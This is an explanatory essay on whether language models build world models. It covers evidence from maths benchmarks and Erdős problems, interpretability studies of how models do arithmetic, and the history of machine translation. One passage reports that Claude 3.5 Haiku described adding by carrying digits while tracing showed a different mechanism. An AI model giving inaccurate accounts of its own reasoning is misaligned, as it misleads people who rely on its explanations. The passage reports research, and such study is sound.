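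Sutskever makes a different argument in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023). He assumes that artificial neurons may not be very different from biological ones, and infers that a large network that guesses the next word very well may be doing something not so different from what people do when they speak. This argument is much weaker than the one from compression, because two systems can produce similar output by different means, as Shallit's comparison of aircraft with birds assumed.

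### Problems that nobody had solved

In an earlier interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel suggested to Sutskever that a system trained to predict what people write could match people but perhaps not surpass them. Sutskever disagreed. Mathematics has since become the best place to test this, because people can check the results and know which problems are still open.

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of original problems by expert mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest group. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes 43 problems, two of which are public. A system may write and run programs while it works, and it must submit a definite answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems then in the group. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model of that name scored 98 per cent. Within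 days, Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that AI systems had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and that Epoch considered the test saturated.

People who think these systems have internal models argue that they cannot simply be retrieving answers to unpublished problems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to part of it, which complicates this argument. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 55 per cent of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could not see and 25 per cent of those it could. The difference was not statistically significant, and a leak would be expected to produce the opposite result. Retrieval did help with one problem, where the model apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. The model still had to recognise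 that the preprint applied.

Open problems are a stricter test because there is no complete solution to retrieve. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Paul Erdős's questions, chose 68 open conjectures for their interest and difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours and no human guidance. The systems had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the other four systems settled none. Astra settled three more in less systematic attempts, some with larger budgets. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 had been solved, with or without AI, and many of those solutions came from a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

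One of Astra's proofs is short enough to outline. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and a tree is a connected graph with no loops. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines must contain every tree with k points. Astra's proof considers every way of putting the n points in order, and for each order it counts the points that have a line to the first one. If the graph has m lines, the total over all orders is exactly 2m(n − 1)!. The proof then shows that if some tree with k points is missing, the total cannot exceed (k − 2)n!. Combining the two gives

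2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, and so m ≤ (k − 2)n/2

A graph with more lines than that must therefore contain the tree. Counting the same thing in two ways is an old technique, but nobody had made it work on this problem in more than sixty years.

### Search, checking and many attempts

A critic can accept all of this and still doubt that the system has a model of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem. The system might know many such methods and try combinations until the checker accepts one. Lean makes this practical, because a wrong proof wastes only time. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026) reports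 that up to 10,000 copies of a model worked together and produced about 130 billion tokens, while researchers passed ideas between groups. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom cite, has complained that companies announce successes without saying how many problems they tried.

The Erdős run addresses Tao's complaint, since its designers fixed the problems and the budget in advance. It also gives some idea of how much success depends on repeated attempts. Astra solved one conjecture in all six of its attempts and another in all four, so luck across many attempts cannot explain those two. The second concerns the prime numbers that divide the sums of pairs from a set. For the set {1, 2, 3}, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Astra proved that the number of primes must grow quickly with the size of the set. Its four proofs appear to include three different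 arguments, which would be odd if it were reproducing one stored text. Luck may have mattered more for the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which Astra proved in one of three attempts. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, and 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures solved none of them.

Search also needs guidance. If a proof took 30 steps and each step offered 20 plausible moves, there would be about 10³⁹ sequences to try, so something in the network has to pick out the promising ones. That could be a representation of the mathematical objects or detailed knowledge of which moves tend to follow which, and we can't tell which from the finished proof. So these results are strong evidence against simple retrieval, but they help much less in distinguishing an internal model from a rich set of learned techniques.

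They are also indirect evidence for Sutskever's argument, which is about predicting text. OpenAI later trained Astra with reinforcement learning too, which rewards a system for successful results, and some of the ability may come from that training.

### Shortcuts that predict almost as well

The argument from prediction is incomplete because a real network need not learn everything that perfect prediction would require. In the detective story, working out the culprit reduced the loss from 2.08 to 0.11. If a network learns only that the murderer in such books is usually a prominent character whom nobody suspects, and this raises the right name's probability to 0.4, its loss falls to about 0.92. That is nearly 60 per cent of the improvement, without any reasoning from the clues. In a novel of 100,000 words, the remaining improvement averages less than 0.00001 per word, and training may find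 plenty of easier gains elsewhere.

Defenders can reply that keeping track of who knows what also helps predict thousands of other words, in this novel and in other writing about people, so a general ability is more useful than the culprit's name alone would suggest. But this reply depends on the network using one mechanism across all those cases. It could instead learn many separate shortcuts that each work in one kind of text.

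Compression doesn't close the gap either. The total in the sums example included the size of the predictor, but the usual training loss counts only the errors. Engineers choose the number of weights beforehand, and a network with spare capacity can store a table without increasing its loss. The pressure to learn rules comes from having too little room to store everything in the training text. It should therefore be strong for regularities that appear in many variations, like addition, and weak for facts or phrases that recur in nearly the same form.

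Even a network that finds a general rule may not find the one that people use. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny transformer to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. At first it memorised the answers in its training set and failed on other sums, but much later it began to get those right too. The researchers found that it was turning numbers into rotations and combining them. This is a correct model of clock arithmetic, but someone who searched the network for the columns and carrying that people use on paper would have missed it. Similarly, a network could predict the planets' paths, as Kepler's laws do, without representing gravity, which explains those paths in Newton's theory.

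### What researchers should find

If the view is right, probes should be able to recover facts about the world from a network's activity, including facts that the text never states. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, makes this prediction and argues that critics like LeCun confuse the interface with the representation. A network's inputs and outputs are tokens, but the activity between them may represent the state of the world. Dubois also argues formally that every language model is already a world model, whose "state" is the text so far and whose only action is to add a token. That definition is too broad to support the view, because a table of which words follow which would also qualify. Sutskever said that the more accurately a network predicts the next word, the higher the fidelity of what it learns. This implies a more specific prediction, that probes should recover more accurate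 facts from better predictors.

The network must also use what it represents, and showing this requires an intervention. An experimenter could leave the story unchanged and alter the network activity that represents the size of Bar-Hillel's box, so that it represents a smaller box. If the network uses this representation, the probability of *plume* in the French translation should rise.

Finally, a network with the right internal model should handle new cases that follow the same rules, as column addition handles longer numbers. Researchers test this with altered sentences and street maps, and with ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules a system has to discover by playing. Sutskever has become less confident about this kind of generalisation. He said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November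 2025 interview* adds that he was puzzled that they did so well on benchmarks but so badly in practical use, and that he suspected reinforcement learning or poorly chosen training data was the cause. If he is right, the fault lies in how developers train the models, and learning to predict text could still build good internal models. But his critics would also expect poor generalisation from a network that had learned mostly shortcuts.

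## The view that networks learn many narrow rules and only partial models

A network that generalises badly can still contain more than associations between words. On a third view, training gives the network a very large collection of rules of thumb, which researchers call a "bag of heuristics". Each rule works for some inputs, and together the rules produce right answers over the range that the training data covered. Beyond that range they no longer combine correctly, and the network gives wrong answers.

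Suppose a language model completes "226 − 68 =" with 158. If it uses many narrow rules, as this view holds, an experimenter should find parts that respond to real properties of the numbers, such as their size or last digit, although none of these parts subtracts. Damaging one of them should cause errors mainly in the subtractions to which its rule applies. If the model had instead memorised the answer, the parts that produce it would respond to that particular string. If it had one general procedure for subtraction, the same parts would do the same work for every pair of numbers.

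### Mitchell's comparison with astronomy

Melanie Mitchell came to this view partly through the failures of earlier networks. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she describes a network trained to recognise malignant skin lesions. In the training photographs, malignant lesions more often had a ruler beside them, so the network learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. Another network played the video game Breakout well until researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. Language models are much less brittle, but Mitchell thinks they may rely on far more shortcuts of the same kind.

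She borrows a scale of models from Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, who ranks them by the questions they can be used to answer. A look-up table gives only stored answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. A simulator of gravity could calculate what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

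In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell (2025) compares Othello-GPT, the board-game network that Ng cited, to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by adding circles to other circles. A group of students found that the network had learned many rules about small parts of the board. These rules nearly always give the right result, but they would not carry over to a larger board. Mitchell concludes that there is not yet strong evidence of abstract world models in language models.

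### How a language model subtracts 68 from 226

Arithmetic is a good test because its correct general procedures are well known. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested four language models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, on arithmetic problems with whole numbers up to 300. To find which parts of a model help to determine its answer, they ran it on one problem, such as "226 − 68 =", and replaced one part's activity with that part's activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this raised the probability of 38, the second problem's answer, that part helped to determine the answer.

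In the smaller Llama model, a few attention operations copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position. Units in the layers of the second half of the network then raise the probabilities of particular answers. About 200 units in each of these layers, roughly 1.5 per cent, are enough for the model to get sums right. One unit responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, when it has certain digits in certain places, or when the two numbers are equal.

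The table shows how four such rules can together pick out 158. The first rule comes from the study, and the other three are invented examples of types the researchers found.

| Rule favours results that are | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Between 130 and 160 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Even | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Numbers ending in 8 | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

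The researchers matched 91 per cent of the most important units to a recognisable type of rule. They then switched off the units of each type in turn. As the view predicts, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on the sums that the rule applied to, and by less on other sums. Accuracy stayed well above zero because other rules still contributed to the right answer.

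The smaller Llama got 97 per cent of additions right but only 84 per cent of multiplications. The sums it got wrong had more relevant units, on average, than the sums it got right, so a shortage of rules does not explain its errors. But those units gave the correct answer slightly less support, and some rules failed to respond to sums they should have covered.

This is good evidence about how the models handle small numbers, but much weaker evidence that their rules break down outside the training range, since the researchers used no numbers above 300. The results may also depend on how the models read numbers. Llama 3 treats a number such as 226 as a single token, so its input does not separate the digits that people add column by column. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models reading one digit at a time might work differently.

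### Two paths to 95

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two paths running in parallel.

One path estimates the size of the sum. It uses features, which are patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable property. Features for adding "something near 57" feed into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates another for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. It looks up the combination of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

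No step in this process corresponds to carrying the 1. The process should also produce a characteristic error. If the estimate had come out near 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which is ten too low.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But the same two sets of features as before were active when it produced the sum. According to the researchers, the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions in its training text, while training shaped the calculation itself separately. Asking a model how it works is therefore a poor way to find out whether it has a general procedure.

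The feature for 6 + 9 covers only one pair of final digits, but the model also uses it in text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year of publication. The journal's numbering implies a starting point of 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A bag of heuristics can therefore contain parts that work in many contexts.

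The method in *Circuit Tracing* replaces parts of the model with more readable components trained to approximate them, then follows the calculation through these replacements. The resulting diagram may therefore omit some of what the original model does, although the change from 1995 to 1998 supports this part of the diagram.

### Networks that settle on one procedure

The small network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock ended up with something quite different. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorised these quickly, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language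 Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

The rotations it combines are like those of five clock hands that turn at different speeds. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score from each hand:

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), where k is the speed of the hand

For 55 + 71, the ordinary sum is 126, so the answer on this clock is 13. With c = 13, a + b − c is 113, which is a whole number of turns for every hand, so each cosine reaches its maximum of 1. If the five hands count equally, 13 scores 5, while the neighbouring answer, 14, scores about −2 at the network's speeds of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The same calculation works for every pair, including those that were not in the training set.

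Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Removing the others, about 95 per cent of the total, slightly improved it. In Llama, by contrast, switching off one type of rule mainly reduced accuracy on the sums that rule covered.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network built the general procedure gradually, while it still held the memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only when training removed those answers. Training included a penalty for large weights, which favours compact solutions, and without such a constraint the network never generalised. One would expect this from the earlier argument about compression, because the penalty discourages storing a table.

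Language models learn under very different conditions. Arithmetic is a small part of their training text, and training rarely requires them to master one operation completely. In Pythia, one of the four models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, the rules built up steadily from the earliest training stage they examined, and no general procedure replaced them. A transformer can learn a general procedure, though. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer on ordinary addition and verified its whole algorithm, including its handling of rare cases, with no known failures.

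Even on clock arithmetic, networks do not always learn the same procedure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier researchers got qualitatively different mechanisms by changing the training settings. A general procedure can also be hard to recognise. Networks that learned to multiply on a clock seemed to use a disorderly mixture of all frequencies, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed them with mathematics suited to multiplication and found that they were turning multiplication into addition, as logarithms do.

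On a seven-hour clock, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is the second power and 6 is the third. We can multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents, 2 and 3, and taking the fifth power, which is 5. The answer is correct because 12 is 5 more than 7. A single procedure like this can look like many unrelated rules when researchers analyse it in the wrong terms, and they could make the same mistake when they conclude that a language model has only a bag of heuristics.

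### Making "partial model" precise

Because the view claims only that networks learn partial models, its defenders could explain any result by calling every success part of the model and every failure a gap. They need to say in advance which inputs the model covers. Researchers can then measure how often it is right within that range and how quickly its accuracy falls beyond it.

High accuracy does not show that a network has a model of arithmetic, because a large enough lookup table would also achieve it. A network with such a model should also answer related questions consistently. For example, someone who knows that 226 − 68 is 158 can work out 158 + 68. Pythia got 30 per cent of additions right but only 4 per cent of subtractions. In the smaller Llama, roughly 45 per cent of the important units for each operation were unique to that operation. Both findings suggest that these networks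 learned partly separate rules for related operations.

The model must also affect the output, as the 6 + 9 feature does. Under the least demanding definition of a world model that Millière and Buckner discuss, a system's internal states must mirror the relations among things in some domain, and its success must depend on that mirroring. A stricter definition requires the model to be coherent across the whole domain. Another requires that the system can use the model to work out what would happen in situations that have not arisen. A bag of heuristics can meet the first definition without meeting the others, so people who agree about the experiments may still disagree about whether a network has a world model.

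Millière and Buckner draw a related distinction in reasoning between computations that depend on particular content, such as producing *cat* after "Curiosity killed the", and those that apply in the same way whatever the content, like a rule of logic. They think evidence is growing that transformers can learn the general kind, but that it is less clear how far actual language models do. They cite evidence that language models form a general circuit for syllogisms, but that conflicting knowledge about the world can override it. So a model may fail because it has no general rule, or because something else in the network overrides the rule it has. Beckmann and Queloz likewise suggest asking which mechanism handles a given task, since one network can contain both general procedures and shortcuts.

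### People use rules of thumb too

One objection to this view is that people also rely on heuristics, and we don't conclude from this that they cannot reason. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true. The argument is invalid, since the same reasoning would imply that dogs, which also need water, are flowers. Millière and Buckner report that language models make the same kind of error, and that they tend to be less confident on the problems that take people longer.

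Mitchell accepts that people probably use a mixture of abstract models and heuristics, but she argues that they can't learn nearly as many specific rules as a language model can. She guesses that limited memory, speed and energy, together with a changing environment, force people to form more general models. The clock network gives this some support, since it generalised only when training penalised large weights, but it doesn't show why people generalise.

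The objection is a good reason not to deny that a system reasons merely because it uses heuristics. But it does not count against the claim that language models mostly contain narrow rules, because that claim is about how the models work.

### What would count against the view

Finding a single procedure that an ordinary language model uses for all its sums would refute this view most directly. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark claim to have found something close to this in three mid-sized models. The models represent numbers along a helix, a spring-shaped coil, and add two numbers by combining their positions, much as the clock network combined rotations. Interventions showed that the helix strongly affects addition and subtraction.

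Nikankin and colleagues had argued that similar earlier findings described only part of a more complicated mechanism. The two accounts may also overlap. Distance along a helix can represent a number's size, and position around it can represent the last digit, so a unit that responds to numbers ending in 8 might be responding to one part of a general representation. To tell the accounts apart, researchers could disable everything except the helix calculation. If the model still did equally well on all kinds of sums, the case for many separate rules would be much weaker.

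A model's behaviour could also be evidence against the view. If a model answering without written working or a calculator stayed accurate on numbers far longer than any in its training data, rules tied to particular ranges could not explain it. Perfect accuracy on familiar numbers would not settle the question, because a large enough collection of rules could cover them all. Quanta Magazine points out that a language model has room for a vast number of heuristics.

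The view could also overstate what networks learn. Memorisation would be the better explanation if a model's accuracy depended mainly on how often each exact sum had appeared in its training text, and if units that seemed to track size or last digits had no effect on its answers to new sums.

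## What the move from rules to statistics in translation shows

People on every side of this argument cite the history of machine translation. Because statistical systems outperformed hand-written grammars, some conclude that learning from data always works better than building explicit models. Others say that the old systems understood language and the new ones don't, or that other tasks can be done without understanding because translation was. Whether the history supports any of these conclusions depends on what each kind of system contained and how well it translated.

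### Why hand-written rules multiply

The rule that pairs *like* with *plaire* only exchanges a subject and an object. German needs a more drastic rule for "Sam likes to swim in the lake". The natural translation is *Sam schwimmt gern im See*, which expresses the liking with an adverb, *gern* ("gladly"), and makes *swim* the main verb. A transfer system could produce it in four steps:

1. The program looks up each word, removing endings as before, and finds *like* both as a verb and as a preposition (as in "Sam swims like a fish").
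2. The parser applies its English grammar, which allows only the verb here. It builds a structure with *like* as the main verb, *Sam* as the subject and *swim in the lake* as the complement.
3. A transfer rule removes *like*, promotes the other verb and adds the adverb: like (subject: X, complement: V) → V (subject: X, adverb: gern). Dictionary rules replace *swim* with *schwimmen* and *lake* with *See*.
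4. The generator chooses the form *schwimmt*, puts *See* in the dative case, contracts *in dem* to *im*, and arranges the words in German order.

Each rule is easy to write, but the rules affect one another. If Sam *liked* to swim, the past tense has to move from *like* to *schwimmen*. If he likes it "very much", that phrase has to become *sehr* and attach to *gern*, because the verb it modified is gone from the German sentence. "Sam likes the lake" needs a separate rule because it has no second verb to become the main verb. Even the case of *See* depends on the verb, because Sam swims *im See* but jumps *in den See*. A set of 1,000 rules has 499,500 pairs. Most never interact, but the linguists have to find the ones that do, and they often find them when a translation goes wrong.

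Rule-based systems need more rules to handle exceptions. Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, gives an example in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (Norvig, 2011). Dictionaries list *quake* as a verb that takes no object, but he found the sentence "It quaked her bowels." If a linguist rejects the sentence, the parser fails on it, but letting *quake* take objects makes the grammar also accept many sentences that nobody would write. A probabilistic system can treat the object as possible but rare.

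Building the vocabulary also takes a lot of work. In the debate that Knoblock printed, Eduard Hovy, who led language research at the Information Sciences Institute in California, estimated that a system needs at least 120,000 words to cover much of English or Spanish. In an hour, a person can write only a handful of detailed entries, while a statistical program can go through thousands of possible word pairs.

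### Choosing the most probable sentence

The best-known statistical system came from IBM, where researchers took methods from speech recognition and applied them to translation. Their program, Candide, translated French into English. As Berger, Brown and colleagues (1994), in *The Candide System for Machine Translation*, explain, they imagined that every French sentence had started out in English and passed through a noisy channel that turned it into French. To translate a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e that most probably produced it. Bayes' theorem gives

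P(e | f) = P(e) × P(f | e) / P(f)

Since P(f) is the same for every candidate, the program can ignore it and choose the e that maximises

P(e) × P(f | e)

P(e) comes from a language model, which scores how likely the sentence is as English. P(f | e) comes from a translation model, which scores how well the French matches it. With invented figures, three candidates for *la maison bleue* might compare like this:

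| Candidate | P(e) | P(f \| e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the house blue | 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.00000002 |
| the blue house | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.000002 |
| the white house | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 |

The translation model here ignores word order, so only the language model can distinguish between the first two candidates. The language model alone would rank "the white house" highest, because it is the most common of the three phrases, but it gives the wrong colour.

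Candide's language model estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it. Its training text contained about 75 million different three-word sequences, and more than 53 million of them occurred only once. Most sequences in a new sentence would therefore be rare in that text or missing from it. To avoid giving the missing ones a probability of zero, the model mixed in the frequencies of word pairs and single words.

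### Working out what *das* means

The translation model has to learn which words correspond, although nobody has marked this in the training text. IBM's simplest version, Model 1, does it by repeated counting. Suppose the only training data are three pairs of phrases in German and English:

- *das Haus* / the house
- *das Buch* / the book
- *ein Buch* / a book

At the start, each of the four English words has a probability of 0.25 as the translation of *das*. For each English word in a pair, the program then divides one unit of credit among the German words in that pair, in proportion to the current probabilities. These are all equal at first, so the program splits the credit for *the* equally between *das* and *Haus* in the first pair, and between *das* and *Buch* in the second. *Das* receives 1 unit from *the*, 0.5 from *house* and 0.5 from *book*. Dividing by the total of 2 gives new probabilities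 of 0.50 for *the*, 0.25 for *house* and 0.25 for *book*.

The second round uses these new values. In the first pair, *the* has a probability of 0.50 given either *das* or *Haus*, so each still gets half the credit for it. In the second pair, *the* has a probability of 0.50 given *das* but only 0.25 given *Buch*, which also occurs with *a*, so *das* gets two-thirds of the credit. Across both pairs, *das* gets 0.5 + 0.667 = 1.167 units of credit for *the*, and a third of a unit each for *house* and *book*. Its total is 1.833, so the new probability of *the* given *das* is 1.167 / 1.833, or about 0.64.

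| Translation of *das* | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| house | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| book | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| a | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

A third round gives about 0.75, and the value keeps rising towards 1. The noisy-channel formula uses the reverse probability, that of *das* given *the*, but the numbers are identical in this small example.

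Model 1 does slightly more than count which words appear together. *Haus* appears once, with both *the* and *house*, so a simple count doesn't show which of them it means. After two rounds, Model 1 gives *house* a probability of 0.57 and *the* 0.43, because *das* appears with *the* in another sentence pair too and is therefore the likelier match for it. The program has inferred which words correspond, although the data don't include this information. But the result is only a table of relations between words, which anyone can read and which contains no information about houses themselves.

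IBM trained Candide on 2.2 million sentence pairs, mostly from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in French and English. Four further models covered what Model 1 leaves out, such as word positions and how *not* becomes two French words, *ne* and *pas*. Berger and colleagues report that only 5 per cent of the system's errors happened because the program failed to find the highest-scoring sentence. In the rest, the formula gave a wrong translation the highest score.

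### From the Georgetown demonstration to Candide

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a program that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English using 250 words and six grammar rules. The researchers had chosen the sentences to suit the program. One of the organisers, Léon Dostert, suggested that machines might translate the literature of several fields within five years, and government funding followed. In *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States*, Bar-Hillel (1959) estimated that in 1952 he had probably been the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on the subject. By the end of 1958 there were the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers.

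Bar-Hillel was unimpressed by a later demonstration at Georgetown. The group had already analysed most of the text for the program, and when the machine received a text that had not been fully prepared, the output was sometimes ungrammatical. He offered to find a sentence in a Russian chemistry text that the group's method could not handle, and to do so within a week of seeing the method's details.

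In 1966 a committee advising the US government, known as ALPAC, concluded that human translation was better and cheaper, and American funding largely disappeared. Yorick Wilks points out in *Corpora and Machine Translation* (Wilks, 1993) that the committee had judged the economics of the existing systems, not their scientific merit. Even so, people often remember its conclusion as a verdict that rules could not work. SYSTRAN, which grew out of the Georgetown work, later overcame the economic objection by finding buyers for the quality it could offer at its price. By 1991, companies were selling several translation systems for less than $100,000 (Church, 1991).

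The IBM group began in the late 1980s, while its manager was away on summer holiday. In *Oh, yes, everything's right on schedule, Fred* (Brown and Mercer, 2013), two of the group's members recall that a colleague had heard about the Canadian proceedings from a stranger on a plane. Nobody on the project spoke French. An anonymous reviewer of their first paper wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science" and that researchers had recognised by 1950 that the statistical approach was mistaken.

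Bar-Hillel had held a similar view. In his 1959 report, he warned against overrating statistics and said that a machine should never choose a translation merely because it was the most frequent one. But he also doubted that machines unable to learn would ever translate consistently well. Later history supports that doubt more than his warning.

### What the government tests measured

The US defence research agency DARPA (at times called ARPA) funded Candide and two rival projects and tested them against each other. *Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993) describes the 1992 round, in which readers answered questions about the translated texts and expert panels judged their quality. The organisers soon dropped the panels, which were hard to assemble and rarely agreed.

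Later rounds relied on people who read only English. To measure fluency, they judged whether each sentence read like good English, without seeing a correct translation. To measure adequacy, they judged how much of the information in each fragment of a professional translation appeared in the machine's version. To measure comprehension, they answered multiple-choice questions.

*The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) gives the results for January 1994, when 13 systems already in regular use also took part. These are the French-to-English scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

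| Measure | Highest score | Candide | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.851 (XLT) | 0.781 | 0.684 (SYSTRAN) |
| Fluency | 0.554 (XLT) | 0.524 | 0.339 (WINGER) |
| Adequacy | 0.786 (XLT) | 0.638 | 0.548 (French Assistant) |

Candide came within 0.03 of XLT, a commercial system, on fluency but was 0.148 behind on adequacy, a gap about five times as large. One would expect this from a program whose language model pushes it towards plausible English whether or not the content is right.

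The ranking of individual systems evidently depended on the year and the measure, so one result cannot decide between the rule-based and statistical approaches. Wilks had reported that in earlier, unpublished tests the rule-based system SYSTRAN did significantly better than Candide on texts that neither had trained on, and that its quality varied less. In January 1994, however, SYSTRAN came last for comprehension in French.

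Among the systems tested on Spanish, the research system PANGLOSS, which used a knowledge base as well as grammar, came last on all three measures. SPANAM, which the Pan American Health Organization used in its daily work, came first. But PANGLOSS was designed to work with a person's help, which the test didn't allow. Hovy, whose institute helped to build PANGLOSS, adds that the agency kept widening the range of texts, which forced the team to put less information into each dictionary entry and to gather entries automatically. The result shows how hard it was to give a system enough knowledge in three years, but not how well a system with enough knowledge would have done.

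### Stone soup

Wilks accused IBM of using statistics like the stone in the folk tale, where a traveller claims to make soup from a stone and persuades the villagers to add vegetables for flavour. He wrote that the purely statistical version had stuck at about 40 per cent of sentences translated acceptably, and that IBM had made further progress by adding linguistics.

IBM's own accounts confirm the additions. Candide originally had to learn separately that *parle* corresponds to *speaks* and *parlent* to *speak*, even though *parle* and *parlent* are forms of the same verb, as are *speaks* and *speak*. The team therefore had the program convert both languages into an intermediate form, translate between those forms, and then restore the English endings. These are the three stages of a transfer system, with the middle stage using probabilities. Brown and Mercer took a two-week French course,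 and Mercer entered the forms of 12,000 French verbs into the computer. They recalled that they had never opposed linguistics but hadn't known any.

Wilks argued that there was a natural limit to how well purely statistical translation could work. A model that processes three words at a time can't capture connections between words that are farther apart, and extending it even to four would take too much computing. He gave the example of a news report that calls one man a priest, a Spaniard and Juan Fernandez Krohn. A translator has to know that these are the same person, since "the Spaniard" may sound wrong in a Spanish newspaper.

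He also noticed a way around this limit, since any regularity will show up in the statistics if the text is large enough. He remarked that a model with a memory of 75,000 words could easily generate whole novels, but dismissed this as impractical. He also found it hard to imagine answering questions or writing summaries by purely statistical methods. Language models now do both, with memories longer than 75,000 words, so the limit he described applied to the methods of 1993, not to learning from text in general.

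At a 1992 conference on the two approaches, Farwell argued for theory in *In Defense of Rationalist Approaches to MT Research*. He asked bilingual people to translate the sentence "NCR said it had not decided whether its board would meet before then." Companies don't literally speak or decide, and one Chinese version had "they" making the decision. Nearly all the translators wrote the equivalent of "directors" for "board". Farwell took this as evidence that translators work out the situation the words describe. But he called his defence weak, because if a theory can explain each choice, some statistical account must be able to match it.

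By 1996 the sides had moved closer together. Hovy reported that every system in the government programme had come to use both methods, because builders of statistical systems added linguistics to improve quality and builders of rule-based systems added statistics to widen coverage. Wilks predicted that such hybrids would be the only way forward. Sergei Nirenburg still thought language was too open-ended for the statistical methods of the time. But he conceded that if those methods succeeded, rule-based translation might lose out, just as chess programs built on human strategy were consistently losing to programs with less built-in knowledge.

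### How the forecast turned out

For about twenty years Wilks was largely right. Statistical systems moved from single words to phrases, and some then learned grammar-like rules for rearranging them. Progress still depended heavily on the amount of training text. Philip Resnik, a computational linguist who chaired the discussion after Brown and Mercer's talk, said it was depressing to spend a year on an interesting idea and then get a bigger improvement by doubling the training data.

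In 2014 Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues at Google, and separately a group in Montreal, trained neural networks end to end to translate, using sentence pairs. Google began moving its public service to a neural network in 2016, and reported that on simple, isolated sentences the network made about 60 per cent fewer errors than the phrase-based system it replaced. Linguists did not supply these networks with verb tables, transfer rules or a grammar.

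Wilks was therefore wrong that good translation would continue to need symbolic structures, whether people wrote them or programs extracted them from text. His broader claim that translation needs some representation of structure may still be true, because a network could have formed one during training.

Hand-written rules lasted longest where people could limit the input or where the two languages were very similar. From 1977 to 2001, the rule-based program Météo translated Canadian weather forecasts from English into French. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and a few fixed sentence patterns, so linguists could find most of the interactions between rules. Companies got the same advantage by having technical authors write manuals in restricted English, and the French textile institute similarly restricted the language of its abstracts. Closely related languages, such as Spanish and Catalan,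 have mostly the same word order and grammar, so a system needs few transfer rules to translate between them. The open-source project Apertium began with such pairs in 2005.

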